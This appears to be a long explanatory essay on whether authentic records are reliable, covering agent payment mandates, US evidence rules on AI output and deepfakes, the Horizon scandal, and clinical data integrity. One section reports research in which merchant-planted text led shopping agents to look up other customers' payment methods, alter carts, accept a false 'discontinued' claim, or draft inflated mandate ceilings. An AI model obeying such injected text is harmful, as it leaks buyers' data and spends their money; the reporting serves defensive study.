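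Suppose Ana is about to board a plane and wants the agent to buy the shoes when the price falls. She first signs two open mandates, which set limits: one pair of running shoes in size 40, from any of three named shops, for no more than $120, by Sunday. The mandates include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. On Saturday the agent finds the $110 pair and signs the final (closed) mandates with its own key. Ana's signature covers only the limits. The agent sends the open and closed mandates together, and the shop and the credential provider must each check that the purchase is within the limits.

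### Ana's dispute

Suppose a charge of $160 appears on Ana's statement, and the shop insists that she agreed to it. The dispute handler recalculates the digest of the shop's copy of the cart. If the shop raised the price after Ana approved the cart, the new digest won't begin with 7c1e, and the copy can't be used as evidence that she agreed. The handler also verifies both mandates against the digest and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. The genuine cart shows $110, which should settle the dispute, though AP2 leaves it to banks and card networks to decide what follows from the evidence.

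The same records would count against Ana if she complained that the shoes were blue after approving a cart that listed them as blue. This is fair, and it gives merchants a reason to like the system.

If the parcel contained sandals, or never came, the mandates and receipts wouldn't help either side. They show what Ana authorised and that the shop and the processor accepted it, but nobody has recorded what went into the box. Ana would need evidence of delivery, which the shop or its courier would make. Much as in the home visit, the people who want to be paid would control the record.

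Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is also mainly useful at this stage. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes it as after-the-fact proof of what a buyer authorised. It could help Ana's bank establish that she agreed to $110, but it could not have stopped her agent from choosing bad shoes.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

A shopping agent reads product descriptions written by merchants, so a dishonest merchant can plant text that changes what the agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Louck and colleagues quote the AP2 protocol's security document as saying that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and the protocol instead tries to limit the damage.

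*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested version 0.1 with a purchase of basketball shoes, had already found that correct signatures do not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. Louck and colleagues ran much larger tests on the sample code for version 0.2, using the small Gemini models that the sample agents run by default, or those models' successor.

| What the merchant's text got the agent to do | Success rate | Does it leave a trace? |
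|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment method | 90% of 50 attempts | Yes, in the lookup |
| Put an unlisted item, altered price or different payee in the cart | 56% of 50 | Yes, the cart differs from the listing |
| Choose a dearer product | 73.3% of 90 | No |

In the third attack, the merchant gives the agent no instructions, only the false claim that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. The agent accepts this claim and recommends the more expensive product. The cart then contains a real product at its listed price, and every signature on the cart is valid.

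These rates are for an attacker who has had practice. The researchers rewrote the text for the first attack over three rounds, and its success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%. Also, the 73.3% is how often the agent recommended the more expensive product. A buyer who was present might have looked at the price and refused, but she would have little reason to if her own agent had just told her that the cheaper pair no longer existed.

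The choice of model matters a lot. The third attack worked between 23% and 73% of the time on seventeen Google models and 41% on GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which tended to treat the merchant's statement as something to check. This is encouraging for buyers who use a model like that, but it doesn't help a shop or a bank, because a mandate looks the same whichever model filled the cart.

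Limits set by the buyer stop some attacks. When Louck and colleagues applied them to carts that attackers had altered, a list of permitted payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect the money, and a ceiling at the listed price blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling blocked none of the 597 unrequested extras, because the total hadn't changed. It also does little against the discontinued-product trick if the buyer has allowed a generous budget.

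The researchers suggest asking the buyer to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match and the buyer hasn't set a budget. This rule flagged all 68 successful third-type attacks they tested. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium-product requests that gave no budget, but none of the eight that gave one. People who see such prompts often will presumably start to click through them without reading.

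When the buyer is absent, the limits matter more, and an attacker can target them directly. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this on their own test system, since they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant's text claims that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled later, so the agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no named payee. The user, reassured by the merchant's explanation, approves it, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. The attack works only because an earlier software update had weakened the agent's own check on such changes. However, it involves no forgery, and in a dispute the mandate would support the merchant.

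A missing limit is like a manual entry in home care in that the record is valid but contains nothing to check. Google's sample agent for buyers who are present leaves the list of limits empty, and the accompanying library reports no violations for an empty list. That is reasonable if the buyer reads the cart carefully, but risky if developers copy the sample into products where nobody does.

### Tying the cart to the payment

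A buyer's signature also has to stay attached to the purchase it was for. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) dealt with version 0.1, in which an attacker could reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction. It proposed including in each mandate a digest of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, so that a mandate for one purchase would fail if anyone presented it for another.

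As specified, version 0.2 closes the gap between cart and payment. Both of Ana's mandates contain the digest of the same cart, so a payment mandate for the shoes should fail against any other checkout. In the software, however, a careless developer can skip this check. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a payment mandate that referred to the right open checkout but to a different final cart. AP2's library accepted the mandate when the calling program supplied only the digest of the open checkout, and rejected it when the program also supplied the digest expected for the final cart.

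Jiang and colleagues also found a weakness in the list of permitted shops. If a shop's identification number is blank, the library compares names and web addresses instead, so a different shop with the same name and web address on its record passes. They say other parts of a real payment system might still catch either problem.

Other flaws are unrelated to the mandates themselves. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists 14 vulnerabilities in Google's version 0.2 sample code and attributes three to the specification, so fixing the sample wouldn't remove those three. It seems that version 0.2 fixed the design of the link between cart and payment, but that buyers still depend on each company to implement it properly.

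The available checks also depend on the method of payment. With a card, the issuer can check the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before any money moves. With a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value, the only automatic check is in the token's own program, which checks what the buyer's wallet signed but not the mandate. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that in x402, a widely used stablecoin payment system that can work with AP2, the signature fixes the recipient, the amount and the time limit but usually not the order. If a shop sells two things at $110, a payment for one can pass as payment for the other.

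The wallet also signs a number that normally serves only to prevent the same payment from going through twice. Replacing it with a digest of the order closes this gap, because the shop can calculate the digest from its own quote and check that it matches. Controlling who submits the payment is harder. In 98.7% of the 26,653 payments that You and colleagues sampled, anyone holding the signature could have submitted the payment, although the money would still have gone to the named recipient. If an outside company submits payments for an ordinary merchant account, allowing only that company to submit them requires routing the money through an intermediate program. The wallet then shows that program as the payee, so the buyer signs a request that doesn't name the shop.

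## Whether an authentic record is a reliable one in court

If Ana's dispute over the shoes reached a US federal court, the shop could probably get its signed cart into evidence in a few minutes. An employee would confirm that the shop's system made the record, and the digest would show that nobody had altered it since. If the shop also offered a computer program's estimate that Ana had "almost certainly" read the product page, the record of that estimate could be just as authentic, but the judge should also ask whether the program's estimates are reliable. American evidence law has one set of rules about where evidence came from and another about whether an expert's method works. Problems tend to arise when evidence passes the first set and nobody applies the second.

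### The source rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in federal courts, and most states have similar rules. Several of them are source rules.

| Rule | What the party offering the evidence must show | How high the bar is |
|---|---|---|
| 602, personal knowledge | The witness saw, heard or otherwise perceived what they describe | Low: the witness's own word can be enough |
| 803(6), business records | Someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event, and the firm keeps such records routinely | Moderate: an employee can certify this, and the other side must then show that the record is untrustworthy |
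| 901(a), authentication | The item is what the party claims it is | Low: a reasonable jury could believe it |
| 901(b)(9), processes and systems | The process or system produces an accurate result | Low in theory, but some judges want more |
| 902(13), certified machine records | The same as 901(b)(9), in writing | A qualified person's certificate, with notice to the other side |
| 902(14), certified copies of data | The copy matches the original, normally because their hash digests match | The same |
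| Chain of custody (part of authentication) | Who held the item between its collection and the trial | Low: a gap usually makes the evidence weaker and seldom excludes it |

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true, because the other side can't question the person who made it. The business-records rule makes an exception for routine business records, which courts trust more because the firm itself relies on them. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver had given an account of a crash two days after it happened and died before the trial. The railway tried to use the exception to admit his account, but the Supreme Court refused because the railway collected such statements for lawsuits and didn't need them to run trains. A home-care agency's visit notes would probably still qualify, even though the agency profits from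 them, because it writes them every day.

Hearsay requires a statement by a person, so courts generally don't apply the ban on hearsay to a reading a machine produced by itself. This makes sense, since nobody can cross-examine a machine, but it also means that machine records aren't subject to one of the main checks on human ones.

A video meets the bar for authentication if the judge finds that a reasonable jury could conclude it is genuine. A judge who privately thinks there is a 30% chance that it is genuine should still admit it if reasonable jurors could disagree, and let the jury decide.

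A hash certificate has the even narrower purpose of letting a technician prove, without coming to court, that the file on the prosecutor's laptop matches the file on the defendant's phone. The match doesn't show that the file is genuine, because two copies of a forged video also have matching hashes.

### A source rule with accuracy in it

Rule 901(b)(9) requires evidence that a system "produces an accurate result", whereas most other methods of authentication connect a particular item to its source. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants the rule repealed because he thinks questions of accuracy belong elsewhere in the rules of evidence.

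*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, searched federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and found only nineteen that dealt with authentication under the rule. The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in twelve. The party offering the evidence had relied on 901(b)(9) in only two. Thirteen opinions mentioned the easier method of calling a witness who knows the item.

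Some judges in the nineteen opinions take the word "accurate" seriously. A federal court in New York declined to give blanket approval to spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A court in Mississippi held that certificates for a UPS truck's movement data were not enough because they didn't address the system's accuracy. We can't tell from these opinions how often lawyers use the rule, because many disputes about authentication end in an agreement or a spoken ruling.

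Both certificates were signed, but neither gave the judge a reason to think the data were accurate. These judges noticed, but a party can often avoid the issue by having an employee testify that "this is the printout from our system." This easier method is another exception route, and parties with the least accurate machines have the most reason to use it because the employee doesn't have to show that the system gets things right.

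### The reliability test for experts

Rule 702 is much more demanding. A party that wants to use an expert's opinion must persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
2. The opinion is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert applied those methods reliably to the case.

The third and fourth requirements grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that their mothers had taken. Their experts had reanalysed earlier studies and concluded that the drug could cause such defects. The lower courts excluded the experts because other scientists did not generally accept their approach. The Supreme Court replaced that single test with several considerations, including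 whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether it is generally accepted. (The children still lost, because the lower court applied the new test and excluded the experts again.)

Deciding whether to admit expert testimony is a form of output evaluation in which the judge mostly assesses the expert's method and leaves the conclusion to the jury. The judge may think the conclusion is wrong and still admit it if the method is sound. The Supreme Court qualified this in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), which allows a judge to exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

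The judge's question under Rule 702 therefore differs from the one under Rule 901 in two ways. It is about whether the method works, and the judge must answer it personally. If the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a method is reliable, the judge must exclude the opinion, whatever a reasonable jury might think.

Judges aren't especially good at evaluating science. Courts went on admitting bite-mark comparisons for years after *Daubert*, though nobody had shown that dentists could reliably match a bite to a person. But the *Daubert* test at least gives a defendant's lawyer a chance to raise the problem.

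### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702's reliability test applies to experts. A prosecutor could instead call a technician who ran a face-recognition program and printed the answer without knowing how it works. The technician gives no opinion, so the rule doesn't clearly apply. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes such a witness as one who merely "pressed the button".

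The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded with a draft Rule 707, which it published for comment on 15 August 2025. The first of the draft's two sentences covers "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A court would be able to admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The second sentence exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments". By the time comments closed on 16 February 2026, the committee had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

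Supporters of the rule argue that a party shouldn't be able to avoid the reliability test by presenting AI output without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, saying that AI outputs "often function like expert testimony". The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to the National Law Review, such tools are currently admitted under the ordinary rules on relevance and authentication "without facing a true reliability hearing".

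The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposed the rule but shared the committee's goals, pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", read literally, includes a computer printout. It also argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule about AI evidence offered without an expert might suggest to lawyers that they don't need one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). She seems right about the current law, but the objection is still fair as a point about lawyers' habits, because those who had never thought of offering AI output by itself would now have a rule that explained how.

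A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet and that the committee should wait.

The committee met on 7 May 2026 and rewrote the draft, which now covers "artificial intelligence" rather than machines in general. The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system works. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice. The new draft meets the foundation's second objection fairly well. It may not meet the first, because the new definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which would include a satnav that predicts an arrival time.

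The committee's draft explanatory note also lists what a judge would usually consider: whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and how much the other side has learned about it. The list also includes what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. The reliability test therefore depends partly on provenance, because nobody can check how a program was applied if it kept no record of its settings.

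The committee then decided not to send out the new draft. It explained in its report to its parent committee's June meeting that it wanted to hear from technical experts in the autumn first. According to the Texas Law Review essay, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the autumn meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes in Boston on 15 October 2026. Neither rule became law as a result, and Brinsa wrote five days later that the committee had still not approved its separate draft on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

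### One blurred number plate

Suppose a shop's camera films a car hitting a cyclist at night and driving off. The number plate is a grey blur in the video. A police technician runs the video through an AI enhancement program, which produces a sharp image of a seven-character plate. The characters match Dan's plate, and prosecutors charge him.

The original video is easy to authenticate. The shop's manager can testify that the camera was working and that this is its recording, or the camera company can certify it under Rule 902(13). The technician certifies under Rule 902(14) that the police copy has the same digest as the shop's file. If the disk spent a weekend in an unlocked drawer, Dan's lawyer can tell the jury, but the matching digest makes it unlikely that anyone tampered with the file that weekend.

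The enhanced video is almost as easy to authenticate if the prosecutor describes it carefully. The technician can truthfully testify, "I gave the program this file, and this is what it produced", which authenticates the exhibit as the program's output. Calling it "a video of the car" would be misleading, because the program added detail that the camera never recorded. The program had learned from other pictures what number plates tend to look like, and it filled in the smudge with something plausible.

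Under Rule 702 or the new Rule 707, the prosecutor would have to show that the program reads such plates correctly. Suppose somebody has tested it on several hundred plates filmed at the same distance and in the same light, and it got each character right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all seven right is

$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%$$

With a better camera and 99.5% accuracy per character, the figure would be about 97%. The two enhanced pictures might look equally sharp to a juror, so a test result is more useful than the picture. If nobody had tested the program on plates this small, a judge should probably exclude the exhibit.

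The strength of a 48% reading as evidence also depends on how the police found Dan. If a witness had already named him, and the program then produced his plate number without having been given it, the match would be strong evidence, because a wrong reading would hardly ever match his plate. If the police found him by searching for the plate, the match is unsurprising, and they may well have the wrong car. An officer who wants a conviction could be tempted to misremember the order of events. A dated log of when the technician ran the program and when Dan's name first came up would help establish which happened first.

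In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the defendant in a Washington State triple murder case offered a phone video that an expert had enhanced with AI. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. The judge excluded it, mainly because specialists in forensic video did not accept the technique. The jury could still see the original. Washington uses the older general-acceptance test, but the result would probably have been the same under *Daubert*.

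### Horizon

The British Post Office scandal is a clear example of what happens when a court accepts records as authentic and assumes they are accurate. From about 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Independent shopkeepers known as subpostmasters ran most of these branches. The Post Office held them responsible for missing money, but Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist.

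A bug in Horizon came to light at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015. A subpostmistress recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash, the screen seemed to freeze, and she pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so her accounts were £24,000 short. The log accurately recorded what the computer had done. A hash chain would have verified it, and a Fujitsu employee could have sworn truthfully that it was Horizon's own data. But its four entries were poor support for the claim that four bundles of cash had changed hands.

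Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once barred computer records from English criminal trials unless the prosecution showed that the computer had been working properly. The courts made this requirement easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were in order. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, concluded in 1997 that the section served no useful purpose, partly because most computer errors are either obvious or caused by mistakes in entering the data. Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts went back to the common-law presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

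A defendant could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the lists of known errors. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly before her trial for more information about Horizon's problems but didn't get what she needed. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others. By then more than 900 people had been convicted in cases based on Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office.

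Computers usually work, but presuming that they do can mislead a court because prosecutors pick out the accounts that show shortfalls. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches each produce a monthly account and Horizon wrongly shows a large shortfall in one account in 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters steal similar sums 50 times a year, 14 out of 64 large shortfalls, or 22%, are false, even though the system is right 99.99% of the time. A jury that hears only how reliable the system is in general will badly underestimate the risk that the defendant is innocent.

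Fujitsu staff made matters worse by giving prosecutors statements certifying that the computer had been operating properly, in language that closely followed the repealed section 69. When more than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the judge, Peter Fraser, found in 2019 that Fujitsu had a standard form of words for these statements, although one of its witnesses had denied it. He also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, so even the integrity of the records had been in doubt.

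Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single Act in May 2024. The presumption was still in place in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it. The ministry wanted to focus on evidence that software generates and exclude what a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. The distinction is sensible but won't always be easy to draw, because a phone photograph now involves a good deal of software too.

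It isn't clear that the American rules would have saved Misra. A Horizon balance would probably count as a business record, or be admitted with a certificate from Fujitsu. Rule 707 might not apply, because adding up transactions is hardly an expert opinion and an old accounting system doesn't make predictions. Her best hope would have been a judge who took Rule 901(b)(9) as seriously as the one in Mississippi did. She most needed the list of known errors, and neither a source rule nor a reliability test helps much if the other side can withhold it.

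### Fabricated exhibits

Horizon's records were genuine but wrong. A deepfake (a fake photograph, video or recording made with AI) isn't a record of the event, so authentication is the right test for it. The worry is that the test is too easy to pass.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was flat, the face was fuzzy, and the same expressions repeated every few seconds. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. She refused the plaintiffs' request to reconsider, in which they argued that she had only suspected the video was fake and had not proved it.

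Kolakowski caught this fake by looking at it, but better ones will be harder to spot. Hany Farid, probably the best-known expert in digital forensics, has begun to doubt his own abilities, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). At the Boston meeting, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Brinsa, who reports this, notes that Anderson works on provenance standards with C2PA. That work gives her relevant knowledge and perhaps a reason to favor labels over detectors.

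In a Texas case that Brinsa describes, an informant gave federal investigators fabricated audiovisual material, and a grand jury indicted someone based on it. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI was involved. The rules committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

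That survey is the best evidence on how common the problem is. Of the 931 federal judges who replied, 15 (under 2%) had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, most of them only once. The count covers suspected fakes and genuine exhibits wrongly called fake, but not fakes that went unnoticed. The survey also leaves out state courts, which hear nearly all family disputes.

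The committee decided in May that deepfakes were too rare to justify a new rule yet, but it has drafted one to keep in reserve. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who alleges that an item is an AI fabrication must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step makes authentication considerably harder. Ordinarily, a woman who plays a recording of her husband threatening her can authenticate it by testifying that she recognises his voice. Under the draft, this would not usually be enough once he had produced real evidence that the recording was fake, because a good fake could fool an honest witness. The committee's reasoning is sound when the witness received the recording from somebody else, but weaker when she made it herself, since she could be lying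 about that but could not have been fooled.

She would then need the file's history. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, has proposed eight warning signs that could support a challenge. By Brinsa's count, at most two can be seen or heard in the exhibit itself. The others include missing metadata (the data a device stores about when and how it made a file), inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. A bank with a well-run archive will have no trouble avoiding these signs, but a recording could show several of them simply because its owner forwarded it through a messaging app and then lost the phone.

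### Crying "deepfake"

The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it is to dismiss a genuine video as fake. Legal scholars call this the liar's dividend. Making the allegation costs nothing, but if every allegation led to a hearing with experts, a rich defendant could make a poor plaintiff's best evidence too expensive to use.

The first step of the draft rule deals with this by requiring evidence of fakery before the judge holds an inquiry. Courts already do something similar. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message. The appeal court upheld the trial judge's decision to stop him, because he had nothing to connect the demonstration to the messages in his own case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but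 the judge overturned the result.

Canadian courts have reached much the same position under their existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance that judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

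These decisions protect genuine evidence at some risk to victims of fakes. The defendant in the Texas case knew that the events had never happened, but presumably had no access to the informant's files. Under the draft rule, that defendant would need evidence of fabrication before the judge would hold an inquiry, and whoever made the fake would have the best evidence. Judges can reduce this problem by ordering the party who offers a recording to hand over the original file and its metadata before anyone has to prove anything. If that party can't produce the original or explain where it went, the challenger could cite the missing original as a reason for the inquiry under Capra's list.

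## Whether traceable data make scientific findings more trustworthy

A judge can order whoever offers a recording to hand over the original file, but journal editors usually publish medical trials without seeing the data on individual patients. The authors submit averages, tables and a description of their methods, and peer reviewers judge whether these seem sound. In 2020, two papers on COVID-19 passed peer review even though all but one of their authors had no access to the patient data, which a company called Surgisphere kept confidential. When they retracted the papers, the authors wrote that they could "no longer vouch for" the data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, calls this statement illogical, presumably because people who have never seen the data could not have vouched for them earlier.

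Peer review is a form of output evaluation, as are science's other two main checks, replication and statistical screening. Replication, in which another team repeats the study, is the best check because it can expose a bad design or a lucky result as well as false data. Miyakawa (2020), in *No raw data, no science*, cites projects that could reproduce only 11% to 25% of findings in cancer research and about 36% in psychology. Statistical screening means looking for numbers that an honest study would rarely produce. If a trial assigns patients to groups at random, the groups should be similar in age and weight, but not more similar than chance would plausibly make them. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist and journal editor, applied this test to one researcher's trials in 2012. The investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values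 for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

A provenance rule requires the individual measurements, a plan dated before the study began, or a log that the scientists can't edit. None of these shows that a study was well designed, but checking them takes much less time and money than replicating the study. Carlisle spent a little over 24 hours on one especially bad spreadsheet, while a large heart trial can cost more than $500,000 a year.

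### Records that drug companies must keep

The strictest source rules apply to companies that test and make medicines. A 1997 US regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records in place of paper. Firms must control who can use the system, tie each electronic signature to its record, and keep an audit trail, an automatic, time-stamped log of entries, changes and deletions. If a nurse corrects a blood pressure from 150 to 140, the log keeps both numbers.

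Inspectors want records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. An inspector can judge most of these qualities from the record and its log, but has to check accuracy against something else, such as the hospital's own notes on the patient.

"Complete" was a useful addition because of a common way to cheat. Suppose a batch of tablets must contain at least 95% of the labelled dose but really contains 94%, and the test has a typical error (standard deviation) of one percentage point. The batch has a 16% chance of passing a single test. If a technician repeats the test up to five times and keeps the first pass, the chance becomes

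$$1 - 0.84^5 \approx 58\%$$

A technician can retest a failing sample until it passes and report only the passing result. That result comes from a real test, with a real name and time on it, and only the audit trail shows the earlier failures. The FDA calls this practice "testing into compliance", and technicians have hidden it by labelling the early tests as trial runs or by switching the audit trail off. In 2005 Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled all its products after inspectors found that staff had turned failing results into passing ones.

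Regulators have been tightening these rules. ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on running clinical trials, tells trial sponsors not to disable audit trails. It has applied in the EU since July 2025, and the FDA adopted it as guidance that September. European regulators are also rewriting Annex 11, which covers computer systems in drug manufacturing. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft from an international network of inspectors, would forbid shared accounts that can change data, because nobody can tell who made an entry through one, and would stop production staff from editing or deactivating alarm logs. It would also require software to check whether important numbers typed in by hand are plausible, which adds a small check on the data themselves to rules about their source. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer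 Systems and AI* (2025).

The same consultation covered a new Annex 22 on AI, whose draft kept generative AI out of critical manufacturing uses. The draft also required firms to prove that a model's test data were independent of its training data. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that this requirement conflicts with using language models whose training data are unknown. In June, EMA (2026), the EU's medicines agency, planned to publish Annex 22 in early 2027 and expected a mature draft of new rules on computer systems in clinical trials by late 2026. The ban on generative AI may not survive, because comments on the draft suggested support for allowing it. EMA was still considering the comments when it held a workshop that summer.

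Drug-company trials differ from university trials in many ways, so the effect of their audit trails is hard to isolate. Journals that started asking for data provide better evidence of whether traceability makes findings more trustworthy.

### Asking for each patient's data

Between February 2017 and March 2020, Carlisle checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He found false data in 67 of these (44%), but in only six of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%). By "false" he meant copied data, impossible values and incorrect calculations, so the count includes some honest mistakes. He judged 43 of the trials fatally flawed and called them "zombies".

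The trials with spreadsheets differed from those without. For the first two years, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial already looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal asked for them from everyone in seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, India and Egypt. Either policy could have put more bad trials into the spreadsheet group before he examined any data.

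Comparing the two periods is more informative because it counts every trial. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before the policy change and in 61 of 212 (29%) after it. He knew where each trial came from and admits that the zombie verdicts were his opinion. But authors are unlikely to have become seven times as careless or dishonest within a couple of years, so much of the increase must come from being able to see the data. Statistical screening would have been a poor substitute because, at the threshold the *New England Journal of Medicine* chose, it would have passed 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

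Researchers write their own spreadsheets, so a spreadsheet is not an independent record of a trial. Carlisle was still evaluating the researchers' output, but the spreadsheets gave him far more of it to check. A paper typically gives about ten averages for the patients at the start of a trial, whereas the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, and few people can invent thousands of numbers without leaving a pattern. When Carlisle sorted the rows of one file by age, height and weight, he could see blocks of copied patients. In another trial, the researchers explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

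The policy mostly exposed bad trials, and it kept many of them out of one journal, *Anaesthesia*. At least 24 of the trials with false data later appeared in print, only three of them in that journal. Two of those three were published after their authors corrected what seemed to be honest errors. The journal published the third trial before asking for its data.

Better evidence of prevention comes from a later period, when *Anaesthesia* asked everyone for patient data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes requests to the teams behind 68 trials in 2023 and 2024. Teams sent the data for 59 trials (87%). Six teams reported errors in their own papers before anybody at the journal had pointed one out, and one team withdrew. There was no comparison group, but the timing makes it likely that the request led them to check for errors.

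### Forty-one requests for raw data

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor of the journal *Molecular Brain*, handled 180 manuscripts up to September 2019 and requested raw data for 41 of them, such as complete laboratory images and the numbers behind each graph. Researchers withdrew 21 of the 41. Miyakawa accepted one of the remaining 20 and rejected the other 19 because the data were insufficient, and in seven cases the data did not match the results in the paper.

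Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed. But he asked for raw data only when results looked "too beautiful to be true", so his 41 cases can't show how common the problem was among the other manuscripts. He also asked for exact p-values and extra statistical corrections, and some authors may have preferred a less demanding journal. Bramley's 87% suggests that most authors can produce their data when an editor asks everyone, although the two journals cover different fields.

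As with Carlisle's trials, the rule did more to protect the journal than to protect science. Fourteen of the 40 withdrawn or rejected papers came out elsewhere, 12 of them in journals that required or recommended sharing data with readers on request. Miyakawa wrote to all 12 sets of authors to request their data. Ten didn't reply, one refused, and one sent a single sample per condition instead of six. Authors have little reason to satisfy readers once an editor has accepted their paper, so a promise to share data later is nearly worthless. *Molecular Brain* has required authors to deposit their data before publication since March 2020, with exceptions for confidential information.

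### Registering the plan first

Trial registration creates a record of a plan. Before they recruit the first patient, researchers enter the trial in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and name the main outcome by which they will judge the treatment. Without this, they could measure ten outcomes and present whichever turned out best. For a useless drug, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so with ten independent outcomes the chance that at least one does is

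$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$$

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements, all funded by one US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two (8%) reported such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so researchers could have claimed success in many of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

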